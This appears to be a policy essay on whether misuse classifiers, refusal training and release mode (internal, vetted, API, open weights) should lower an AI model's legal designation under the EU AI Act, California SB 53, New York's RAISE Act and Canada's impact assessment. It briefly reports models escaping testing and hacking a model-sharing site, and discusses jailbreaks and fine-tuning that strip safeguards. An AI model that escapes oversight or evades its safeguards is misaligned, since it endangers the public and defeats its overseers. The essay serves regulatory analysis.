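# Whether safeguards and release mode should lower an AI model's regulatory designation

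## What a regulatory designation is and what triggers it

A regulatory designation is the legal class in which a law places an AI model. It determines the developer's duties, such as notifying an authority, testing the model for dangerous abilities, and reporting serious accidents. Several laws assign the class mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as one multiplication of two decimal numbers. The European Union's AI Act sets a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". The threshold in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is 10²⁶ FLOP.

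Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It could keep the model in-house for its own engineers, or give access to a few dozen partners after checking their identities and intended uses. It could also open a public interface, with a second AI system blocking anything that looks like help with a weapon, or publish the model's files for anyone to download. The danger to the public differs a good deal between these options, since a downloaded copy runs on a stranger's computer, where the company can't block anything. But a rule based only on training compute puts all four options in the same class, because the compute is 30 times the European threshold and three times the Californian one in every case.

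A developer will eventually object that such a rule is unfair. Should safeguards or a cautious release lower a model's designation or reduce the duties that follow from it?

### Why regulators start from compute

Training compute is easy to work out. For the standard kind of language model, a good estimate is six operations per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with one trillion parameters that trains on 50 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹² × 5 × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure in the example. Compute can also be calculated from the hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. At that rate, training the example model would take about 30,000 chips running for a year.

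The developer chooses the size of the model and the amount of text beforehand, so it knows roughly how much compute training will use. This is a large part of Heim and Koessler's case for using compute as a first filter. Compute also tracks capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between training compute and how well a model predicts text, and models that predict text better tend to be more capable. Outsiders such as cloud providers can check how much compute was used without learning trade secrets. A developer that uses less compute to stay below the threshold will generally end up with a weaker model. Because compute costs money, small firms fall below the threshold.

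Heim and Koessler accept that tests of what a model can do are a better guide to risk, but such tests are hard to run and need a finished or nearly finished model. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an autumn 2024 article, adds that without some cheap filter, every new model would need expensive testing for dangerous abilities, which the largest companies could afford far more easily than start-ups.

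Sources disagree about whether a model's compute total should include training done after the main run. In this later training, developers fine-tune the model on smaller sets of examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. A recital of the AI Act includes it in the total. Heim and Koessler would leave it out, partly because it usually used about 1% as much compute as the main run, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of outside robotics. They also cite estimates that it can add as much capability as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute. Reinforcement learning has become a much bigger part of training since they wrote, so their argument for excluding later training is now weaker.

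### Safeguards and release modes

Heim and Koessler distinguish the model (the source code and the weights, which are the learned numbers) from the system (everything around the model, including the interface people use to reach it). The four releases receive the same designation because a compute threshold applies to the model, while many safeguards and almost everything about release belong to the system.

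A safeguard is any measure meant to reduce harm from a model without removing its underlying capability. (Keeping virology papers out of the training data is not a safeguard in this sense, because it produces a model that knows less virology.) Some safeguards are in the weights themselves, mainly refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests. Others run alongside the model, mainly misuse classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block requests or answers they rate as dangerous. Developers can also verify who users are, keep records and close accounts that look suspicious. Securing the weights matters for all of these safeguards, because anyone who obtains a copy can run and alter it.

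How a safeguard can fail depends largely on where it is located. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty ways of governing models while they are in use and found that fine-tuning removes the protections inside a model, while controls on the developer's platform can survive it. Those controls apply only to people who still have to go through the platform, and who they are depends on the release mode, meaning how people get to use the model.

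| Release mode | Who can use the model | What the developer can still enforce | Training compute in the example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal only | The developer's staff and its own AI agents | Every kind of safeguard, if it chooses to apply them to itself | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Vetted partners | Organisations that the developer has approved | Every kind, plus contracts | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Public interface | Anyone who can open an account | Refusal training, misuse classifiers, account checks, security for the weights | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
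| Downloadable weights | Anyone, on their own machines | Nothing, on copies that others hold | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

A model in the last row is an open-weight model. The rows can overlap. Under tiered access, for example, a developer runs a public interface and gives vetted users fewer restrictions on the same model. Models tend to move down the table over time, from staff to partners to the public. Once a developer has made the weights downloadable, it cannot reverse that step.

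The top row is less safe than it looks, because a model can reach someone else's computers without being released to the public. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

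### What a rule can do with a designation

A regulatory designation can bring a model to a regulator's attention, set the developer's duties, and permit or forbid release. Much of the disagreement about safeguards comes from confusing these three uses.

The mildest of these is making a model visible to regulators. Executive Order 14110, issued in the US in 2023 and since revoked, required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share their safety test results. SB 53 has a similar purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes it as a way to generate evidence, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the basis for it, and public bodies check what they report. New York and Illinois now also have frontier-AI laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*,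 2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American states and other countries still disagree over key definitions and scope.

In the EU, a developer whose model is trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. California also sets a revenue threshold for its large developers. Legislators raised it from $100 million to $500 million while the bill was in progress, according to the California State Assembly's analysis.

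Passing the threshold does not by itself bar a release in either place, but some officials want stronger powers. In November 2026, the Governor of California put forward recommendations for the state to set baseline standards, require independent testing, and have the power to order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

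Safeguards matter more for some of these uses than for others. They are a poor reason to let a regulator lose sight of a model, because the regulator then couldn't check the safeguards. They clearly matter for permission to release, which depends on what will happen once people get access. Their effect on duties is harder to judge, because a strong misuse classifier might make some duties redundant, such as adding another layer of filtering, but can't replace others, such as protecting the weights from theft.

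Heim and Koessler would use compute to pick out models for oversight and closer study, but not as the sole basis for deciding which protective measures a developer must ultimately adopt. The Transformer article proposes the same division: compute determines which models are tested, and the test results determine any restrictions. On this view, a designation based on compute is not meant as a finding that a model is dangerous. A developer who complains that it overstates the risk has misread it, unless the designation automatically triggers heavy duties, in which case the complaint has some force.

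### How well the filter works now

The case for using compute as a filter assumed that the most capable models would be those trained with the most compute. That was a fair description of the leading models in 2024, but much less so by late 2026. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models his company, Anthropic, released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, relays a clarification from Anthropic that the count includes reinforcement learning as well as the main training run. So some of the world's most capable models fall below California's threshold, though they may well be above the European one, which is ten times lower.

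A reply to the same post points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold may keep catching the most capable models for a while, but it is meant to catch every model near the top, and it no longer does.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 covered some models below the compute threshold, but legislators removed them to meet opponents' objections, according to the Assembly's analysis. In the bill's findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), legislators acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may one day pose catastrophic risk and require further legislation. The findings do not mention frontier models from one of the largest companies that fall below the compute threshold, which is the case Kaplan's figure describes.

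Ansari points out that the training total also omits computation done when a model is used, even though a developer can get more out of a model by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem. He suggests that an ability that would otherwise need 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ with enough computation at the time of use. He gives these figures as an illustration and reports no measurement behind them, but more computation at the time of use can make up for less training.

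A threshold can therefore miss capable models as well as ignore safeguards, and fixing one fault may not fix the other. Kaplan's article is about pretraining loss, a possible replacement for compute that measures how well a model predicts text after the main training run and before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that laboratories set common limits partly on that basis. Kaplan sees both merit and drawbacks in the measure. But loss is a property of the raw model, so the four releases in the example would have the same loss. Direct tests of the raw model's dangerous abilities would not distinguish them either. If regulators lower the threshold to catch the models they now miss, it will cover more developers, and more of them will ask for their safeguards to count.

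### Three answers

Safeguard credit is any reduction in designation or duties that a regulator grants because safeguards are in place. The strictest position is to grant none. All four releases then stay in the same class with the same duties, and a good misuse classifier counts only as evidence that the developer has met those duties. This keeps designations stable, because a company can switch off a classifier in an afternoon but can't change how much compute went into a model. The drawback is that a company that guards its model closely has the same legal duties as one that gives the weights away.

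Under a middle position, the model keeps its designation, but the regulator may lighten or waive particular duties that the safeguards make unnecessary. For example, a developer that serves only vetted partners might file less about misuse by the general public but keep its full duty to secure the weights. Heim and Koessler make a similar argument when they say that regulators may impose precautionary measures based on compute, provided they can remove them later if they prove unnecessary. This supports flexible duties more than it supports credit for safeguards. A model may need fewer precautions because it turns out to be weak, rather than because it is dangerous but well protected.

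The most generous answer is to lower the designation on conditions. The model stays in the lower class as long as its safeguards pass their tests and its release mode doesn't change. It returns to the higher class after a rollback, which is when the developer weakens or removes a safeguard that earned the lower class. The partner release and the public interface could then be in a lower class than the downloadable version, even though the weights are identical. This approach would match the law most closely to the danger people face at a given moment, but the regulator would have to know, week by week, whether the conditions still hold. It could not work if a developer earned the lower class with a guarded interface and then published the weights, because the regulator could restore the higher designation but not the safeguards on copies people had already downloaded.

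## What current rules allow a regulator to count

The European Commission, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, has said in writing that good safeguards do not qualify a model for a lighter designation. California and New York have no procedure for requesting one. Canada deducts points for protective measures, but only for software that government departments use to make decisions about people, which is very different from frontier AI. Once a model is in the regulated class, though, its safeguards and release mode do change what its developer has to do, sometimes in odd ways.

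### Contesting a designation in the EU

The AI Act puts a general-purpose model in its systemic-risk class if the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have these capabilities, but its developer can try to overturn the presumption with better evidence. The presumption applies to the model from the earlier example, which was trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and is offered through a public interface with a good misuse classifier.

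A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will cross it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the developer has to estimate the model's total training compute before the main training run. The notice gives that estimate to two significant figures and explains the method. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer submits any arguments against the classification with the notice. The developer in the example may therefore be arguing about a model it hasn't trained yet, based on a classifier it has only planned.

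Article 52(2) lets the developer argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks because of "its specific characteristics". The developer bears the burden of proof. When the argument is about capability, the European Commission considers whether the argument "manifestly" calls the presumption into question and how far the model exceeds the threshold. A developer has a much better chance with a model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP than with the one in the example.

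The Commission expects the level of ability that defines "the most advanced models" to change as models improve. A model that would have led the field in 2024 could fall well short of that level by late 2026, and its developer could use this to argue against designation.

If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it sends the developer a draft decision. The developer can respond and, subject to confidentiality, see the file. The final decision must include reasons. Filing arguments does not suspend any duties. The full duties apply from the time the model first meets the condition, and a rejection leaves them in place. If the Commission accepts the arguments, these duties end on the day the developer learns of the decision.

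After an acceptance, paragraph 42 of the guidelines requires the developer to notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision are about to change substantially, or if the original information turns out to have been substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission can then change the acceptance to a rejection. A conditional designation based on safeguards would need much the same procedure, but the EU uses it for facts about capability.

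### Why a data filter counts and a classifier does not

A developer might argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, or that the model has them but poses no systemic risk. The guidelines deal with these two arguments separately.

In a dispute about capability, paragraph 35 requires the developer to submit the information it has on what the model can do, including benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished. The European Commission also strongly advises developers to send anything else that bears on capability, such as the model's architecture, parameter count and training techniques, the tools it will probably use, and how the developer selected and processed the training data. A company that kept virology papers out of its training data can therefore cite that decision.

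In paragraph 40, the Commission states that mitigations, whether in place or planned, are "not suitable grounds" for taking a model out of the class if its developer concedes the capabilities. The Commission reasons that a well-guarded model still poses systemic risks, which the developer must keep assessing and reducing. The developer can count its misuse classifier towards that duty. There is some merit in not letting safeguards change the classification, since a safeguard can fail while the underlying capability remains.

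Under current rules, a regulator can count a filter on the training data but not one on the model's answers, even if both are equally good at preventing the model from helping with pathogens on the day of release.

However, filtering data will rarely be enough by itself. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) sets out how developers can meet their safety and security duties under the Act. The Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't follow it has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Every signatory has to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Leaving out virology papers reduces only part of the first risk. The model may still match its best rivals at programming, planning and persuasion, in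 which case it still has high-impact capabilities. Evidence about data would help most where it shows that a model is narrow or weak overall.

Refusal training is harder to classify. It is a training technique, which developers can describe under paragraph 35, and it lowers a model's score on dangerous tasks. But the ability usually stays in the weights, and fine-tuning can bring it back. The Code lists training a model to refuse requests as a safety mitigation, so paragraph 40 probably applies to it. But the Code also lists filtering training data as a mitigation, though its example is data that could teach a model bad tendencies rather than dangerous knowledge. An official applying both paragraphs needs a way to tell a missing ability from a suppressed one. The natural test is how easily someone with the weights could recover the ability, but the Commission has not adopted that test in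 its guidelines.

A developer could take the matter to court. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The developer might argue that refusal training is one of the model's "specific characteristics" because it is part of the weights. The argument looks much weaker for a classifier that runs on the company's servers.

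The Commission can also change its position without new legislation, as it did on a related question in 2025. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the draft guidelines proposed 10²² FLOP as a marker of whether a model counts as general-purpose, and the final version uses 10²³.

For now, developers face the Commission's reading of the rules. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models in the systemic-risk class got extra questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

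### What the 2026 amendments changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. It did not change the articles on systemic risk. The list of amendments on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, has no entries between Article 50 and Article 56. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, which reproduces the consolidated text, still has the presumption at 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission keeps its power to adjust the threshold and add benchmarks.

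The same law did make safeguards decisive elsewhere. It bans AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. If a system's purpose is to produce such images, the ban applies whatever safeguards it has. A company also may not sell an image generator made for other purposes if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent them reliably. The law can therefore treat two image generators with the same underlying ability differently because one has better safeguards.

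European legislators included safeguards in the conditions that trigger the ban, but not in those for systemic risk. The comparison is imperfect because the ban applies to complete AI systems, while the systemic-risk class applies to models. A tester can also look directly for the output that the ban concerns, but it is much harder to establish that safeguards will reliably prevent help with a biological weapon.

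### Where release mode counts in the EU

Legislators considered making release mode part of the trigger. They wrote in the European Commission's *Recital 111*, which explains classification, that thresholds "could take into account" how a developer will place a model on the market or how many users it may affect. The 10²⁵ figure takes neither into account. A model counts as placed on the market whether it is offered to European customers through an interface or as a download.

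Keeping a model in-house may make more difference. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company that uses a model only for research and never sells access to it could argue that the model falls outside this definition. That argument gets weaker once the company plans a release. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the main training run, and the Article 55 duties cover risks from development as well as from use.

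The Commission can count a model's users under Annex XIII, which lists the criteria it considers when it designates a model by its own decision. It can designate a model below the compute threshold if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models in the class. The text at artificialintelligenceact.eu lists seven criteria, including the number of parameters, the results of capability tests and the number of registered end-users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission's research centre has published an external study of this criterion, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025).

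The Annex XIII criteria, which do not include safeguards, can bring a smaller model into the class but don't take a large one out. After six months, the developer of a model that the Commission has designated under these criteria can ask for a reassessment if it has new and detailed reasons, which might include a sharp fall in users.

Counting registered users also works badly for open weights. Someone who downloads a model and runs it at home may never register, so a model with a million downloads could have fewer registered users than a small paid service. The official would have to rely on the other criteria or estimate the model's reach another way.

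Open release lightens the duties of developers outside the systemic-risk class. Article 53(2) exempts them from preparing technical documentation for the authorities and information for companies that build on the model. To qualify, a developer has to use a free and open-source licence and publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so designation adds more duties for a developer that publishes its weights than for one that does not.

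The Code has an exemption that works the other way. Signatories have to protect a model from theft only until they publish the weights or securely delete them. There is no point in guarding a file that anyone can download, but the exemption leaves developers who publish their weights with one duty fewer, even though they have the least control over their models. The security duty also doesn't apply to a closed model that is less capable than some model whose weights are already public.

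The developer must decide before release whether the risks are acceptable, which keeps this from being a loophole. Samwald and colleagues count the release strategy and the ease of removing a model's guardrails among the sources of risk. Safeguards have to withstand attacks, including fine-tuning, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". A misuse classifier can therefore help justify releasing a model through a public interface, but not releasing it for download. The developer also has to leave a safety margin in case people get around its safeguards or switch them off.

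### Lighter duties for "similarly safe or safer" models

The closest thing to safeguard credit in the EU is a provision in the Code for models that resemble one already judged acceptable. This "safe reference model" must either have reached the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have been through a full risk assessment that the developer reported to the AI Office. The developer must also know the reference model well, as it normally would if the model were its own, and have no other reason to think that the model's risks are unacceptable.

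A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it meets three conditions. First, the developer foresees no materially different way the harm could occur. Second, the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. Third, no known difference between the two models, including in their safeguards, would materially increase the risk.

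A developer that meets the conditions has much less work to do. Developers ordinarily have to give outside evaluators free access to the released model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, but Samwald and colleagues waive this requirement for a similarly safe model. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the developer can also skip the independent external evaluation the Code otherwise requires. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, it also need not publish summaries of its safety framework and model report.

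*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, uses Anthropic's models as an example. If the company trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together, shows that Opus, the largest, is safe, and applies similar mitigations to Sonnet and Haiku, it has very little left to do for those two.

Safeguards have a limited effect here. The third condition compares the safeguards of the two models, so weak ones can disqualify a model. But a model that is clearly more capable than the reference model fails on the benchmarks, however strong its safeguards are. If the example model were the developer's best yet, an excellent classifier would not help it qualify. If it were slightly weaker than an earlier model with the same classifier, the developer could drop much of the outside testing, but the model's designation would not change.

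It is worth copying how this arrangement removes particular duties, one risk at a time, when an earlier assessment has made them partly redundant. A model could be excused from some duties on cyberattacks but not on biological weapons. Putting the whole model in a single lower class would lose that distinction.

### Two American executive orders

The United States took a similar view of safeguards in Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, broadly trained model that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. These tasks included helping non-experts make chemical or biological weapons. A model met the definition even if its developer supplied it with technical safeguards meant to stop users from exploiting the dangerous abilities.

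The order required developers to report their test results, the measures they had taken in response, and how they protected the weights. A misuse classifier would therefore be reported, but it would not remove a model from the definition. On open weights, the order called for a study of risks and benefits and set no separate threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so it is now useful mainly as an example of drafting. Its definition settles, through the "even if" clause, whether safeguards affect designation, a question the EU left to non-binding guidelines.

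Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, replaces the compute trigger with classified tests of a model's cyber capability, which are used to designate "covered frontier models." The order is separate from the export controls of the same month.

Testers have to decide whether to leave a model's safeguards on, a choice that doesn't arise when an official counts operations. A model that refuses every hacking request may score close to zero and still be able to break into a hospital's network once someone gets past the refusals. If testers use the public version, the result gives the model credit for its safeguards, even if no one decided that it should. To measure what the model can do, they need a version without the refusals and classifiers. Because the tests are classified, outsiders will find it hard to tell how much the safeguards affected a result.

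### California and New York

California's SB 53 uses only training compute to decide which models it covers, including compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A revenue threshold decides which developers have the heavier duties. A developer can't apply for an exception by showing that its model is harmless or has strong safeguards.

Safeguards appear instead in the duties of a large developer, which must publish a safety framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risk, what mitigations it applies, and how it judges whether they are adequate before it releases a model. The state does not set a minimum standard for the mitigations. A company with a weak classifier has the same duties as one with a strong classifier, though its framework will describe a weaker safeguard, and it can face penalties if it fails to follow that framework.

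SB 53 addresses internal use more than the text of the EU's AI Act does. The framework must cover risks from the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send summaries of its assessments of those risks to California's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. Keeping a model in-house therefore doesn't hide it from the state, but it does postpone the public report that accompanies a release, because SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party.

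That definition of deployment includes giving people a model to modify or copy, so publishing weights counts as deployment, with no exemption and no extra duties. The security provision covers only "unreleased" weights, so, as in the EU's Code, it stops applying once the weights are published.

New York came closer to making safeguards a condition of release. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to implement appropriate safeguards and barred them from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer could have cited its safeguards to argue that the risk was reasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and the amendments replaced most of its text with provisions modelled on California's.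 The law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, treats safeguards, internal use and open weights much as California's does, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, where California usually allows 15 days.

### Canada's deduction

Canada uses a formula to give credit for safeguards. Before a federal department uses software to make or support decisions about people, such as who gets a benefit, it must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. This is a questionnaire from the Treasury Board, which oversees government administration. Some questions measure risk and produce a raw impact score. Others award points for mitigation, such as consulting experts, checking data for bias, keeping an audit trail, or letting staff override the system. The raw score falls by 15% if the department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, and otherwise stays the same.

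Suppose a department's answers on risk add up to 56% of the maximum, which puts its system at Level III (51% to 75%). The department earns 82% of the mitigation points, so its final score is 56 × 0.85 = 47.6%, and the system drops to Level II (26% to 50%). With 79% of the mitigation points, the system would have stayed at Level III, where a human has to make the final decision. At Level II, the system can decide alone.

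The cap on the deduction limits the damage if the mitigations turn out to be poor. A Level III system with a raw score above about 59% stays at Level III, because 85% of its score is still more than 50%. Likewise, a system with a raw score above about 88% stays at Level IV, the highest, whatever mitigations the department adopts.

The formula has weaknesses that would be serious for a frontier model. The department fills in the questionnaire itself and earns points mostly for having a process in place, without having to show that the process withstands attempts to defeat it. The sharp cut-off at 80% also gives a department just below it a strong reason to find a few more points. Making it possible for a human to step in can help a department escape the requirement that a human make the decision, which is an awkward result. A formula that suits a benefits office, where the main dangers are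 error and unfairness, may not suit a model that skilled people are actively trying to misuse.

### The rules side by side

| Regime | Trigger | Credit for safeguards | Effect of release mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP, or a Commission decision | None in the designation; safeguards help meet the duty to reduce risk | Wide reach can bring in a smaller model; open-source exemption ends at the systemic-risk class |
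| EU Code of Practice | Signatory's model is in the systemic-risk class | Less outside testing if the model is no riskier than one already assessed; weaker safeguards can rule this out | Safeguards must suit the release; security duty ends when weights are public |
| US Order 14110 (revoked) | Dangerous capability; reporting above 10²⁶ operations | None; models counted "even if" they had safeguards | No separate threshold; a study of open weights |
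| US Order 14409 | Classified tests of cyber capability | Trigger is capability; leaving safeguards on during tests would give hidden credit | Trigger is capability, not the form of access |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | None; developers describe their safeguards publicly | Internal use covered; open weights count as deployment |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Close to California's | None; an earlier version would have made safeguards a condition of release | Close to California's |
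| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Federal department automates decisions about people | 15% off the raw score at 80% or more of mitigation points | None; the score depends on how the department uses the system |

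## Whether to judge risk before or after safeguards

Canada's questionnaire scores each system before and after mitigation. An official designating a frontier model can likewise choose between two risk figures. Risk before safeguards, which auditors call inherent risk, is the harm the model could do if its safeguards were absent or failed. Risk after safeguards, or residual risk, is the harm still expected while they work as measured. The company's misuse classifier affects the designation only if the official uses residual risk, which gives the classifier full credit.

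Testers need one version of the model to measure risk before safeguards and another to measure it after. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) call these the pre-mitigation model, which refuses nothing, and the post-mitigation model, which has the refusals and filters that the public encounters. If a developer trains a model to be useful and to refuse in the same stage, someone has to build the pre-mitigation model specially for the test.

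Both tests can understate the danger. Testers may not bring out everything the unguarded model can do. With the guarded model, they also can't try every jailbreak (a way to get a model to do what its safeguards should block). Bowen and colleagues therefore treat the guarded model's result as a lower bound on the harm an attacker could cause.

### The circularity argument

One objection to safeguard credit is that it removes the legal reason for having the safeguards:

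1. The designation puts the developer under a duty to keep adequate safeguards.
2. The safeguards lower the risk so much that the regulator cancels the designation.
3. The duty lapses, because it applied only to designated models.
4. Nothing in the law now stops the developer from weakening the safeguards.

Suppose a regulator scores a model's harm before safeguards at 100 and designates any model that scores above 20 after safeguards. The developer's safeguards block 90% of the harm, which leaves 10, so the regulator exempts the model. Over the next year, customers complain about wrongly blocked requests, so the developer loosens its classifier. Users also find new jailbreaks. The safeguards now block only 60% of the harm, which leaves 40, and the regulator has to designate the model. The developer then restores the safeguards, the score returns to 10, and the model qualifies for another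 exemption.

The public bears the higher risk until someone notices the change. If the model keeps moving between the two levels, its average score exceeds the limit once it spends more than a third of the time at 40. The regulator may also be slow to notice, because the developer's duty to test and report may have lapsed along with its other duties.

The problem gets worse as models become more capable. If the harm before safeguards is 1,000, the safeguards have to block 98% of it to reach the limit of 20. Each percentage point of effectiveness lost then adds 10 to the score, compared with 1 for the original model. A small drift in the safeguards' effectiveness, or a small mistake in measuring it, could therefore put a very capable model well over the limit.

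The AI Act could produce the same loop, because the duty to reduce systemic risk applies only to models in the systemic-risk class. The European Commission avoids this by not counting mitigations when it classifies a model.

### What the argument rules out

The argument works against an unconditional exemption, but not against one that requires the safeguards. A regulator could exempt the model only while its safeguards block at least 85% of the harm, and require the developer to keep testing them and report any fall. The developer would break those terms well before blocking fell to 60%. The duty to maintain the safeguards would be a condition of the exemption, so granting the exemption could not remove it. But a developer with these duties is still regulated, so this kind of exemption amounts to a lighter designation.

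The argument also doesn't work against waiving particular duties for developers with strong safeguards. Suppose a designated developer has to block at least 80% of the harm, protect the weights, and pay for an outside study of public misuse every three months. The regulator waives the study for a developer that blocks 90%. The model is still designated and the developer must still block 80%, so it breaks the law if blocking falls to 60%. The regulator must choose carefully which duty to waive, though. If it relied on the quarterly study to know that the safeguards blocked 90%, waiving the study would bring back a smaller version of the same problem.

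A disaster would ruin a developer's reputation and lead to lawsuits, so developers have a real incentive to keep their safeguards even without a legal duty. But that incentive existed before the law, and legislators would have had little reason to create the duty if they had thought it was enough.

### The case for judging risk after safeguards

Risk after safeguards is closer to what the public faces than risk before them. Suppose two developers have models that both score 100 for risk before safeguards. One developer's safeguards block 90% of the harm and the other's block 20%, which leaves scores of 10 and 80. A designation based on risk before safeguards puts both models in the same class, although one exposes the public to eight times as much harm as the other. If most of the legal burden comes with the designation, the careful developer pays for good safeguards and gets little legal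 benefit.

Politicians have made similar appeals to actual risk. When California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill on frontier models, in September 2024, he asked whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and computation or on "the system's actual risks" (Newsom, 2024, *SB 1047 Veto Message*). At a summit in Seoul that year, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated" (quoted in Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). The commitments allow companies to define these thresholds partly by the safeguards they have in place, but they concern the companies' own decisions, such as whether to release a model. Safeguards can reasonably count in a decision about release without also counting in a legal designation.

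*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, bears more directly on designation. Vanschoren argues that high capability does not necessarily mean high risk. He proposes classifying models with both capability tests and safety benchmarks, some of which measure how well a model resists prompts meant to draw out dangerous answers. If designation required both high capability and poor safety results, good refusal training could keep a capable model out. Vanschoren also worries about less capable models with dangerous tendencies, so his proposal could bring some models in. He accepts that expert attackers may get around fixed benchmarks, and also wants human testers and continued monitoring.

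The public also bears the risk that safeguards will fail. Suppose the safeguards in the example have a 10% chance of being useless. The expected harm is then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19, which is barely within the limit. At a 12% chance it is 20.8, and the regulator should designate the model. For downloadable weights, the chance that someone will remove the safeguards is close to 100%, so the risk after safeguards is nearly the same as the risk before them. An accurate figure for risk after safeguards therefore depends on a probability of failure that is very hard to estimate.

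Someone also has to set the limit on acceptable remaining risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains that in safety-critical industries, a "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. Frontier AI developers have largely made that decision themselves, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that without defined tolerances, it can be unclear how much remaining risk they consider acceptable. If a regulator based designation on risk after safeguards, it would need to set its own limit. Otherwise, each developer would in effect choose the standard for its own exemption.

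Bowen and colleagues want developers to report both sets of results to approved government bodies. They describe four possible combinations:

| Unguarded model | Guarded model | What follows for release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No dangerous capabilities found | Refuses reliably | Probably safe through an interface or as a download |
| No dangerous capabilities found | Often complies | May be safe, but safeguards must improve before a more capable model |
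| Dangerous capabilities | Refuses reliably | May be safe through a restricted interface, but not as a download |
| Dangerous capabilities | Often complies | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

Tests of the guarded version alone can't distinguish the first row from the third. But Bowen and colleagues reviewed company reports in early 2025 and found that developers rarely tested both versions. Google's dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 1.5 covered only the guarded model, even though customers could remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it on data of their choice. OpenAI's o1 report, however, compared the two versions in detail.

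### Telling a safeguard from a missing capability

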